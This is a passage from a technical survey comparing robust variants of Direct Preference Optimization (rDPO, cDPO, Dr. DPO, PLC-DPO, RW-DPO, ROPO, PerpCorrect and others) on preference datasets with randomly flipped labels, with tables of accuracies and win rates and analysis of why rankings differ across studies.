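Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs is even harder. The chance of a mistake on each pair falls roughly as $e^{-|d|}$, so avoiding any mistakes requires margins slightly above $\log n$. For the 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs in Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment, $\log n$ is 9.9, which corresponds to odds of about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the better response on every pair. If a fixed share of pairs has margins below some limit, and each pair has a 50% chance of being flipped, the probability of finding every flip goes to zero as the dataset grows, whatever the method. Several annotations of the same pair would provide the missing evidence.

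Detection works much better when errors fall on obvious pairs, as when someone clicks the wrong button. Luo and colleagues simulate this by flipping 5% or 10% of the labels, all on comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction. RW-DPO flags 95% of the flips and only 0.8% of the correct labels, and 91% of its flags are right. PLC-DPO finds 99% of the flips but also flags 15% of the correct labels, so only 35% of its flags are right. Trimmed logistic regression, an older method that discards the worst-fitting comparisons, does about as well as RW-DPO. It finds 94% of the flips, and 95% of its flags are right.

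In this setting, robust methods do improve the direction. The angle falls from 0.150 for DPO to 0.092 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.078 when the labels are correct. When Luo and colleagues lower the threshold to 1.5, so that flips also affect less obvious pairs, RW-DPO finds 70% of the flips. Its angle is then 0.111, no better than those of the closest competing methods.

Luo and colleagues also prove that RW-DPO recovers the direction and the detectable flips as the data grow, even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof requires that true margins grow faster than $\log n$ and that the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction. Flips that follow a misleading feature can violate the condition on the initial fit even when they affect a minority of pairs, and RW-DPO then stays close to DPO's wrong answer. The main theorem also requires a very small threshold for suspecting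 a pair, which none of their experimental settings satisfies. An extension covers some of the simulated settings that can reverse labels, but not those they use on a language model.

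## Flip experiments on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data

On Anthropic's HH data, DPO ranks fewer held-out pairs correctly as more training labels are flipped. Dr. DPO beats it at every flip rate, but most of that lead exists without any flipped labels. Whether cDPO and rDPO help depends on the dataset and the metric. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO's accuracy is about 30 points or more above DPO's on Golden HH, an easier version of HH, but 7 points below it on another chat dataset.

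### The first tests, in 2024

Chowdhury and colleagues, who proposed rDPO, flipped labels only in their film-review data. They trained GPT-2 Large for 1,000 steps on 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99 when trained on unflipped labels. On flipped labels, DPO finished at 0.88, SLiC at 0.90, cDPO at 0.83 and IPO at 0.82, while rDPO stayed at 0.99 at all five checkpoints.

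DPO's score of 0.88 has a standard deviation of 0.32, almost exactly what it would be if 88% of its reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The model therefore probably wrote mostly positive reviews and a minority of plainly negative ones. The deviations therefore describe the spread between reviews, not how much the result would vary between training runs.

The poor result for cDPO fits the theory. If cDPO was given the true flip rate, its target reflected two rounds of 40% flips, which are equivalent to one round at 48% and leave almost nothing to learn. Smoothing did help when the researchers applied it to a reward model and then ran standard RLHF. The mean reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction.

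On HH itself, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the original labels and treated the dataset's own errors as the noise. They tried assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO and got the best accuracy with 0.1, then compared the models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. They report how much each method improved the win rate over the model before preference training:

| Model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
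|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

If these are relative improvements, rDPO's win rate is about 2% higher than DPO's on the smaller model and 4% higher on the larger one. If DPO won 50% of its comparisons, for example, rDPO would win about 51% on the smaller model and 52% on the larger one. This is a small gain, and it was measured on HH without added flips, so it doesn't show how the methods respond to them.

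Wu and colleagues ran the flip test on HH with Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023. They fine-tuned the model on the dataset for one epoch, then trained it on the preference pairs for one more, with β fixed at 0.1 for every method. They left the test labels unflipped and measured win rates by having GPT-4 compare the trained models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
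|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| cDPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

The paper's text reports the 56.67% win rate for DPO, but its tables list it for Dr. DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, IPO was also more accurate than DPO, at 61.45% against 58.54%.

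Dr. DPO has the best accuracy at every flip rate, but flips lower its accuracy about as much as rDPO's. From no flips to 40% flips, accuracy falls by 8.4 points for DPO, 8.2 for cDPO, 7.4 for Dr. DPO and 7.3 for rDPO. Dr. DPO leads DPO by 3.6 points at 40% flips, but it already leads by 2.6 points with no flips.

Wu and colleagues interpret the lead on unflipped data as a sign that HH already contains wrong labels. This is plausible, since *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites earlier work that found more than 25% of HH's feedback to be inconsistent. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model would score only 75%, and DPO's 63.6% would correspond to about 77% on correct labels. But a loss can also do better for reasons unrelated to noise, such as a better effective learning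 rate, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a lead at 0% flips.

The win rates are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO and rDPO both win more often after training on 40% flipped labels than on the original ones, though rDPO's gain is small and Dr. DPO's accuracy drops by 7 points. Wrong labels shouldn't make a model better, so either the win rate varies a good deal from run to run or it depends on something in the answers besides what the model learns from the labels. A larger departure from the reference model doesn't explain Dr. DPO's advantage, since at 40% flips its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference is 7.96, slightly below DPO's 8.32.

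A second set of win rates, at a temperature of 0.7, shows a smaller effect. DPO scores 48.30% without flips and 48.49% with 40% flips, so the flips do no harm by this measure. Dr. DPO rises from 53.62% to 56.71%, and its lead over DPO at 40% flips is 8.2 points, compared with 12.7 in the first set. The often quoted 25.81% improvement is the relative increase from 49.00% to 61.65% in the first set.

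Wu and colleagues also compared the models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with GPT-4 as judge. Dr. DPO beat DPO both without flips and with 40% of labels flipped. IPO did slightly better than DPO without flips but worse at 40%. On the HH prompts, however, IPO beat DPO at 40% flips when the temperature was 0.7, with a win rate of 52.39%. With Llama-2-13B in place of Pythia, Dr. DPO won 63.67% of comparisons, rDPO 60.54%, DPO 59.05% and cDPO 53.52%.

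Dr. DPO improves less on DPO when the noise is in the text. Wu and colleagues masked or replaced 5% to 15% of the tokens in HH and left the labels unchanged. Dr. DPO's accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than DPO's, a smaller lead than on the unaltered data.

### Golden HH makes flips easy to spot

In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (later in 2024), Kong, Xu and colleagues ran the test on Golden HH, a dataset Cai and colleagues had derived from HH. Its chosen responses are stronger than those in HH, so the quality gap between the two responses to a prompt is much wider. The processed dataset has 12,066 training pairs and 654 test pairs, a small fraction of HH's size.

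The PerpCorrect method repairs the labels before training. It uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged per token. For each pair, it subtracts the log perplexity of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. A large positive difference means the model assigns a lower per-token probability to the chosen response, which suggests that the label was flipped.

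This only works with a model that already has the right preferences, so PerpCorrect first trains a copy of the language model on about 50 pairs with verified labels. It then fits two bell curves to the differences across the noisy dataset, one for correct pairs and one for flipped pairs. Next, it takes the pairs at the two extremes, reverses the apparent flips, trains the copy further on these pairs, and recomputes the differences. After several rounds, PerpCorrect reverses every pair on the wrong side of the point where the curves cross and runs ordinary DPO on the result.

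Kong and colleagues call their score reward accuracy and describe it as the rate at which the model's own outputs beat the chosen responses. The numbers look more like preference accuracy, because DPO's score approaches 50% as the share of flipped labels approaches one half, and a small model would be unlikely to beat Golden HH's strong responses 97% of the time. The table shows results for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on Golden HH and on OASST1, a collection of conversations from the OpenAssistant project.

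| Method | Golden HH, 10% flips | Golden HH, 20% | Golden HH, 40% | OASST1, 10% flips | OASST1, 20% | OASST1, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 93.19 | 85.57 | 54.98 | 66.94 | 62.61 | 52.42 |
| cDPO | 97.21 | 92.63 | 66.72 | 67.30 | 61.44 | 49.21 |
| rDPO | 96.49 | 95.73 | 84.55 | 63.95 | 59.47 | 45.20 |
| PerpCorrect + DPO | 98.17 | 97.05 | 96.39 | 71.34 | 69.04 | 68.49 |

Accuracies on Golden HH are high because its labels are consistent. The best models match about 98% of them, so at most about 2% can be wrong or unpredictable. Under Bradley–Terry, 98% agreement corresponds to a typical margin of log 49, or 3.9. If 20% of labels are flipped, a label that favors the worse response in a pair with that margin is a flip 92% of the time. On HH, 75% agreement would correspond to a margin of log 3, or 1.1, and such a label would be a flip only 43% of the time and an honest disagreement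 otherwise.

PerpCorrect therefore needs only a few dozen verified pairs to find the flips. On Golden HH with 40% flips and Llama-2-7B, it reaches 81.4% with 10 verified pairs, 94.2% with 30 and 95.4% with 50, and increasing the number to 200 adds only 0.6 points. The choice of loss matters less once PerpCorrect has repaired the labels. At 40% flips, DPO, SLiC, IPO and rDPO all score between 94.6% and 97.6% on the repaired data, and only cDPO scores lower, at 88.4%.

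Despite the wide gap, plain DPO's accuracy with Llama-2-7B falls from 92.5% at 10% flips to 53.2% at 40%, which is lower than Pythia's 55.2% on the harder HH data. This is surprising because, under Im and Li's theory, well-separated preferences should tolerate high flip rates if training stops early enough.

Part of rDPO's 37-point advantage over DPO on Llama-2-7B (90.5% against 53.2%) may come from a weak baseline. Kong and colleagues also trained reward models for RLHF with the same logistic loss as DPO, and at 40% flips a reward model still ranks 86.3% of the test pairs correctly. The flipped data must therefore contain enough information to recover the preferences, which suggests that either DPO memorized the individual wrong labels or its other training settings were unsuitable.

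The gradients also suggest why rDPO does so well here. At 40% flips, DPO's best possible margin on even the clearest pair is 0.41, which a little memorization can reverse. On a pair with a margin of 2, rDPO's gradient at this flip rate has a size of 2.88 for a flipped label and 2.12 for a correct one. The ratio is only 1.4, compared with seven for DPO, so the correct labels, which are still the majority, outweigh the flipped ones. When strong responses all have something in common, as they probably do in Golden HH, the effect of these majorities adds up across pairs.

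On OASST1, the same model and methods give the opposite result. rDPO scores below DPO at all four flip rates, and at 40% it ranks only 45.2% of test pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Its loss varies about five times as much as DPO's at that flip rate. If OASST1's pairs have less in common with each other, less of this variation averages out. cDPO beats DPO only at 10% flips, by 0.4 points.

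PerpCorrect improves on DPO on both datasets, but it has verified labels to learn from. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it is slow, because it trains an additional model of the same size several times and recomputes every pair's perplexity after each round.

### Searching HH for existing errors

Hölder-DPO is designed to find wrong labels without any verified pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO is not redescending, meaning that the influence of a flipped pair levels off at a constant instead of shrinking to zero. The constant is larger under rDPO and smaller under cDPO, but it is not zero under either.

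Their loss replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind DPO with a Hölder divergence, a more general measure of the distance between two distributions. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the flipped pair, its push is proportional to

$$\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \gamma > 0$$

The new factor $\sigma(m)^{\gamma}$ is the model's probability for the label, raised to the power γ. It is close to zero when that probability is very low. The formula reduces to DPO when γ is zero.

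Fujisawa and colleagues also list Dr. DPO as not redescending, although its weight on each pair is proportional to the same factor, with γ = 1/β′. The disagreement probably comes from the average inside Dr. DPO's loss. For a single flipped pair, the logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving plain DPO, but in a batch of mostly correct pairs, the flipped pair does lose its weight. If this explanation is right, Hölder-DPO is closer to Dr. DPO than the theorem implies.

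To estimate the share of wrong labels, Hölder-DPO assumes that a flipped pair has a probability close to zero under the true preferences, a condition known in robust statistics as tail contamination. Golden HH nearly meets this condition, since a flipped label has a probability of 2% at its margin of 3.9. At HH's margin of 1.1, the probability is 25%, so many of the labels that the method flags could be real minority opinions.

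Fujisawa and colleagues report that Hölder-DPO accurately finds flipped labels in controlled datasets and beats earlier losses on them. It also indicates substantial noise in HH's own labels, and several training methods improve when the pairs it flags are removed. The flags are therefore useful for cleaning HH, but the improvement doesn't prove that the flagged labels are wrong, because removing close or confusing pairs could help training even if their labels were correct.

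### The same losses on other data

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on three other datasets: UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison (general instructions), and TL;DR (Reddit posts paired with summaries). GPT-4 compared ROPO's answers with the dataset's chosen summaries for TL;DR, and with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for the other two. Each table entry gives the win rate without flips, then with 40% flips.

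| Model and data | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.60 → 82.67 | 76.27 → 58.88 | 86.96 → 83.23 | 91.06 → 87.70 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 69.81 → 65.84 | 65.09 → 62.11 | 68.45 → 66.34 | 75.40 → 74.04 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.00 → 49.60 | 59.40 → 49.40 | 62.40 → 52.60 | 79.00 → 75.80 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.50 → 54.04 | 54.04 → 54.16 | 57.76 → 55.90 | 68.94 → 66.71 |
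| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51.06 → 44.72 | 52.17 → 48.20 | 49.81 → 49.94 | 55.90 → 54.53 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.80 → 35.20 | 52.20 → 43.00 | 54.80 → 46.00 | 78.80 → 79.20 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that cDPO and rDPO do not reliably help. For rDPO their own numbers are more encouraging. It is below DPO in all six rows without flips and above it in all six at 40%, by between 0.5 and 10.8 points. At 20% flips it wins three of the six. This is the pattern one would expect from a correction that adds variance at any flip rate and removes more bias as flips increase. cDPO is less predictable: at 40% flips it beats DPO in three rows and loses by 24 points in the first. (DPO's 90.60% in that row is the published score of an existing model, Zephyr-7B-β, and not a run by Liang and colleagues.)

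ROPO leads in every setting, but only part of its lead comes from resistance to flips. On TL;DR, it beats DPO by 16 and 22 points even with no flipped labels. ROPO also trains on data that the other methods don't use, because it replaces the pairs it discards (20% here) with new ones in which its own response is treated as the worse. Results for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback show the effect of each component. At 40% flips, ROPO's loss alone raises the win rate from DPO's 82.67% to 86.34%. Also discarding pairs raises it to 88.07%, and adding the new responses lowers it slightly to 87.70%.

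Newer models give a similar ranking on safety data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained four models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-3-8B, on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the chosen response is the safer one. Their method uses the cDPO loss with a separate smoothing rate $w$ for each pair. Most pairs have $w = 0$. Only those with the most negative margins in the batch are smoothed, and a fixed budget limits the average $w$. Smoothing starts after 30% of training. CompassDPO also pulls the highest losses in each batch towards a threshold, so that a few pairs can't dominate an update.

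Before any labels are flipped, CompassDPO has the highest win rate on all four models and Dr. DPO the second highest. On Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the win rates are 84.0% for CompassDPO, 82.5% for Dr. DPO, 82.1% for rDPO, 69.2% for DPO and 59.5% for cDPO. Liu and colleagues report that CompassDPO's advantage is especially clear when they flip labels. They also measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to prompts from HH. One of two automated safety judges rated 23.1% of Llama-3-8B's answers unsafe after DPO, 30.3% after cDPO, 6.9% after rDPO, 4.6% after Dr. DPO and 4.2% after CompassDPO.

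rDPO's 13-point gain with no injected flips is far larger than any gain on HH. This may be because PKU-SafeRLHF has many wrong labels, or because pushing the model harder improves results on this task. rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every pair and cDPO pushes less, which matches the order of their results on three of the four models. A model that becomes more cautious will give fewer unsafe answers whether or not it has learned to ignore wrong labels.

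### Why the rankings differ

The next table shows how many points each method gains or loses relative to DPO in the same experiment.

| Study | Data and model | Injected flips | Score | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | HH, Pythia-2.8B | 40% | accuracy | +0.1 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | HH, Pythia-2.8B | 40% | win rate | −3.3 | +4.5 | +12.7 |
| Kong and colleagues | Golden HH, phi-2 | 40% | accuracy | +11.7 | +29.6 | not tested |
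| Kong and colleagues | OASST1, phi-2 | 40% | accuracy | −3.2 | −7.2 | not tested |
| Liang and colleagues | TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | 40% | win rate | +7.8 | +10.8 | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-3-8B | none | win rate | −9.7 | +12.9 | +13.3 |

In the studies that inject flips, DPO gets worse as the flip rate rises, except in the win rates at a temperature of 0.7. Results differ for cDPO in particular, partly because of the metric used. On HH, cDPO matches DPO's accuracy but has a lower win rate, as expected if smoothing shrinks the margins without changing their signs.

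The results for rDPO depend more on the data. Kong and colleagues used the same model and flip rates on Golden HH and OASST1, and rDPO gained 30 points on Golden HH but lost 7 on OASST1. The size of the gain also depends on how badly DPO does. On Golden HH, DPO fell almost to chance while a reward model trained on the same labels did not, which left rDPO a lot of room for improvement. rDPO gained 2 points on HH after a single epoch on a much larger dataset.

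The assumed flip rate is another possible cause. If 25% of HH's labels were already wrong at random, injecting 40% flips would bring the total to 45%, and an rDPO run that assumed 40% would correct only half of the shrinkage in small margins. But Chowdhury and colleagues got their best result on the original labels when they assumed a 10% flip rate, well below 25%. Either HH has fewer errors than the estimates suggest, or its errors don't behave like random flips.

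## Flip experiments on UltraFeedback

On UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO win more often than DPO trained on clean labels, even when 30% of their training labels are flipped. Removing noise can't fully explain this, because a method that undid every flip would only match DPO trained on clean labels. Both methods also rank held-out pairs less accurately than DPO. In the most detailed experiment, flips seem mainly to slow DPO's progress, and PLC-DPO and RW-DPO improve faster early in training even when no labels are flipped.

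### PLC-DPO's own flip test

Cho and colleagues published their flip test in August 2026. They train Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method for one epoch on the same flipped copy of UltraFeedback and compare the results with DPO trained for one epoch on clean labels. The table gives win rates on the 80 Vicuna prompts. Two of the methods in it have not been described so far. γ-PO adjusts a target margin for each pair, and RE-PO estimates how likely each label is to be correct and divides the loss between the label and its reverse.

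| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| γ-PO | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

PLC-DPO scores highest at every flip rate, and ROPO is the only other method that stays above 50%. A single run on 80 prompts has a sampling error of 5 to 6 points, and training with different seeds adds more variation. The rise in both methods' scores at 20% flips could therefore be chance, and so could PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO at 20% and 30%. PLC-DPO's lead of at least 15 points over the other four methods is less likely to be chance.

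The table has no row for plain DPO on flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much each method gains over making no correction. It is also unclear which method the rDPO row reports. For this baseline, Cho and colleagues cite a paper by Park and colleagues on controlling answer length in DPO, not the paper by Chowdhury and colleagues that introduced robust DPO, so the row may show a different method with a similar name.

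Cho and colleagues also flipped labels in two other preference collections, Nectar and ORPO-mix, using the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Here the opponent is DPO trained on the same flipped labels, and each score averages three sets of prompts:

| Training data | Flip rate | rDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | none | 48.3 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| Nectar | 20% | 44.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
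| Nectar | 30% | 48.1 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix | none | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-mix | 20% | 40.2 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix | 30% | 41.5 | 51.9 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

The scores of ROPO and PLC-DPO rise with the flip rate because the opponent gets worse, so they can't show whether either method would beat clean-label DPO. Without flipped labels, PLC-DPO has almost no lead on these datasets, though it usually has one on UltraFeedback.

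### Which parts of PLC-DPO matter

Cho and colleagues removed one component of PLC-DPO at a time to find out where its advantage comes from. These runs appear to use clean labels, since the full method's scores equal those in their comparison without flips. The average covers the UltraFeedback, Vicuna, AlpacaEval 2 and Evol-Instruct prompt sets.

| Variant | UltraFeedback prompts | Vicuna prompts | Average of four sets |
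|---|---|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 52.5 | 66.9 | 59.0 |
| No tie state | 52.0 | 65.6 | 57.6 |
| No running mean and standard deviation | 53.1 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| Down-weighting only | 50.4 | 58.1 | 53.4 |
| No flip state | 50.1 | 55.6 | 51.6 |
| Rescaled margins only | 49.5 | 51.3 | 51.2 |
| No warm-up or confidence gate | 44.6 | 51.9 | 48.9 |

Most of PLC-DPO's gain over DPO comes from reversing labels. Without the flip state, its average lead drops from 9.0 points to 1.6. The tie state and the running statistics each add about 1.4 points, which is too small a difference to confirm with one run. Without the initial period of plain DPO and the gate that limits uncertain corrections, PLC-DPO does slightly worse than DPO.

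Cho and colleagues chose the four sets because they show the clearest differences between components. On two of the sets they left out, MT-Bench and HH, the full method loses to DPO. The ablations therefore explain PLC-DPO's gains where it has them. They were run without injected flips, so they don't show which parts protect the method against them. Even without those flips, reversing labels gives a surprisingly large benefit.

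### The rerun with three seeds

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reran the benchmark with PLC-DPO's code and training recipe. With 2,000 prompts, the sampling error for one run is only about 1 point, and they average over three seeds. They also added DPO trained on the flipped labels. Their training set has 19,852 pairs instead of roughly 64,000, so even two epochs give only 621 updates, compared with about 1,000 in one epoch of the original test.

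Each entry is a model's win rate against DPO trained for two epochs on clean labels, averaged over the seeds. The opponent is the same for models trained for only one epoch.

| Method | One epoch: no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Two epochs: no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 32.7 | 29.5 | 25.7 | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
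| rDPO | – | 34.1 | 30.1 | 26.8 | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 48.8 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

After two epochs, DPO scores 15.5 points lower with 30% of labels flipped than with none. rDPO, which is given the true flip rate, recovers about a third of that loss, and cDPO makes it worse. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stay near 54% at every flip rate. RW-DPO's highest score, 55.1% at 30% flips, has a standard deviation of 2.9 points across seeds, so it isn't evidence that flips help.

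After one epoch, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO score about 11 points above DPO with no flips, but they lose more as flips are added. Between no flips and 30% flips, DPO falls by 11.4 points, PLC-DPO by 15.9 and RW-DPO by 17.2. At this stage the two methods are better than DPO but not more resistant to flips. Their scores become flat only after the second epoch, which adds more than 20 points to both methods at 30% flips but only 4 to 5 points with no flips.

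RW-DPO's settings seem to matter little within a reasonable range. The method treats a pair as suspect when its margin is below zero by more than a chosen threshold, measured in robust standard deviations. Luo and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.85, 1 and 1.25 at 20% flips with one seed, and got almost identical validation losses and win rates. A threshold of 0.5 did worse in that two-epoch trial, although the one-epoch runs in the table use it. DPO, cDPO and rDPO were run with the same β, learning rate and number of epochs as the other methods, so their scores don't show how well each could do with its own tuning.

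Preference accuracy gives nearly the opposite ranking. The next table shows accuracy after two epochs, measured on held-out pairs with clean labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| cDPO | – | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 64.0 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 65.1 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 61.2 |

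At 30% flips, cDPO has the best accuracy and the worst win rate. RW-DPO's win rate is 25 points higher than cDPO's, and its accuracy is 5.7 points lower. Flips reduce accuracy most for PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, which lose 3.0 and 3.9 points between no flips and 30% flips, compared with 1.4 for DPO. After one epoch, flips don't reduce DPO's accuracy, which is 64.7% without flips and 65.9% with 30%.

So the flips hardly affect which response DPO prefers, but they greatly affect how often its answers win. The theory of random flips predicts a pattern like this, because flips shrink margins without changing their sign. It doesn't predict that methods with lower accuracy win more often.

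### Flips as lost training time

The win rates suggest a simple explanation for DPO's losses. Flips initially scale the average gradient by $1-2\varepsilon$. If that were still roughly true later, two epochs at 30% flips would move the model about as far as 0.8 epochs on clean labels. Multiplying the number of epochs by $1-2\varepsilon$ puts all eight DPO results from Luo and colleagues in order:

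| Epochs | Flip rate | Epochs × (1 − 2ε) | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4 |

The two runs with the same product, 0.8, differ by less than a point, although one had three times the flip rate and twice the training. This calculation fits eight averages from one model after the fact, so it is a hypothesis. If it holds, most of DPO's drop in performance in this test comes from learning too slowly. Longer training or a higher learning rate could then recover much of the drop, until DPO began to memorize individual wrong labels.

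The optimizer can also explain why cDPO and rDPO barely differ from DPO after one epoch. Near a margin of zero, cDPO multiplies DPO's gradient on every pair by $1-2\varepsilon$, and rDPO divides it by $1-2\varepsilon$. Cho and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying all gradients by the same number changes almost nothing. But AdamW can't restore the signal lost to flips, because flips make gradients cancel each other while leaving their individual sizes unchanged.

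After one epoch, the three methods are within 1.4 points of one another at every flip rate. The gaps between them widen in the second epoch, when the margins have grown and the corrections no longer amount to a common factor.

### Whether the corrections land on flipped pairs

If PLC-DPO and RW-DPO worked by removing noise, their corrections should fall mainly on the flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues checked this against their record of the flips. RW-DPO is more likely to correct flipped pairs than unflipped ones, but it misses most of the flipped pairs. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the flip rate that would remain if RW-DPO deleted every pair it flags.

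| Flip rate | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Share of flags that are flips | Flip rate after deleting all flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% | 16.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% | 25.7% |

In these runs RW-DPO can only reduce a pair's weight, so at most it can delete a flagged pair. Deleting every flagged pair would lower a 30% flip rate only to about 26%. Judging by the DPO results, plain DPO at 26% flips would win about 38% of the time, compared with 55.1% for RW-DPO. Counting pairs somewhat understates the effect of reducing their weight, because RW-DPO flags the pairs whose labels conflict most with the model, and those have the largest gradients. But the gap is wide, and half of the flagged pairs at a 30% flip rate have correct labels.

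Luo and colleagues measured how much weight PLC-DPO's loss puts on the reversed label of each pair and found that it does not target flipped pairs. The weight averages 10% to 12%. Flipped pairs receive 10%, 20% and 30% of it at the three flip rates, exactly the shares expected if pairs were chosen at random. The corresponding shares for RW-DPO are 26%, 43% and 51%.

Cho and colleagues report much more favourable results, with a flip-detection AUROC of 0.731 at 20% flips. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The mean flip weight is 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. These means imply that about 38% of the total flip weight falls on flipped pairs, close to RW-DPO's 43% and nearly double the 20% in the rerun.

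The two groups measured different things. Cho and colleagues used a cumulative score from the training run and looked only at the flip weight. Luo and colleagues included the confidence gate, which determines how much of that weight enters the loss. PLC-DPO's code doesn't store the weights during training, so Luo and colleagues also had to recompute them from the finished model, which had trained on every label twice.

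The timing could account for much of the difference. A model that has not yet trained on a flipped pair can detect the wrong label from what it learned on similar pairs. Once it has fitted that label, the pair is hard to distinguish from correctly labelled ones. PLC-DPO's held-out accuracy of 62.7% at 20% flips shows that its final margins contain some information about unseen pairs, so without this fitting the flipped training pairs should still be somewhat distinguishable. The comparison also favours RW-DPO, whose weights come from the second epoch of training rather than the finished model. A fair comparison would record both methods' weights when they enter the loss.

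Another diagnostic from Cho and colleagues, using what they call hard-pair corruption on Qwen2.5-7B, gives lower AUROCs of 0.293 at 5% flips, 0.368 at 10%, 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. An AUROC below 0.5 means that PLC-DPO tends to rate flipped labels as more reliable than the others. This could happen if the flips fell on pairs where the model's preference was already the opposite of the original label, since flipping the label would then make it match the model's preference. PLC-DPO also identifies far too many pairs as flipped in this test. When 5% of pairs have flipped labels, it gives the "flipped" state the most weight for 26% of pairs.

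Since PLC-DPO judges labels by the model's own margins, an early mistake could reinforce itself. Cho and colleagues tested for this with 20% of labels flipped, extending the initial period of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.734, and the average win rate over three prompt sets rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. In the ordinary run, the first fifth of training accounted for 1.9% of the total correction. Early mistakes therefore don't seem to be a serious problem, although these results don't rule out reinforcement later in training.

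### Why they beat DPO trained on clean labels

Undoing every flip would give 50%. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO exceed that by 3 to 5 points with flips and by 3 to 4 points without them, so they must do something useful that is unrelated to the injected flips. The following explanations are hypotheses, and more than one could be right.

**They may move further from the reference model in the same number of steps.** Clean-label DPO gains 12 points in its second epoch, so the opponent had probably not finished improving. After one epoch on clean labels, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO already do almost as well as DPO after two. A method that simply moves away from the reference model faster could beat this opponent without detecting any flipped labels.

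Both methods could plausibly do this. RW-DPO gives less weight to pairs that contradict the model's current preferences, and Luo and colleagues observe that this makes the margins larger. PLC-DPO goes further and reverses such pairs, so that they reinforce those preferences. If the answers stop improving beyond a certain distance, faster methods would reach the same plateau at every flip rate given enough time. This would explain why their scores still fall as the flip rate rises after one epoch, but are flat across flip rates after two.

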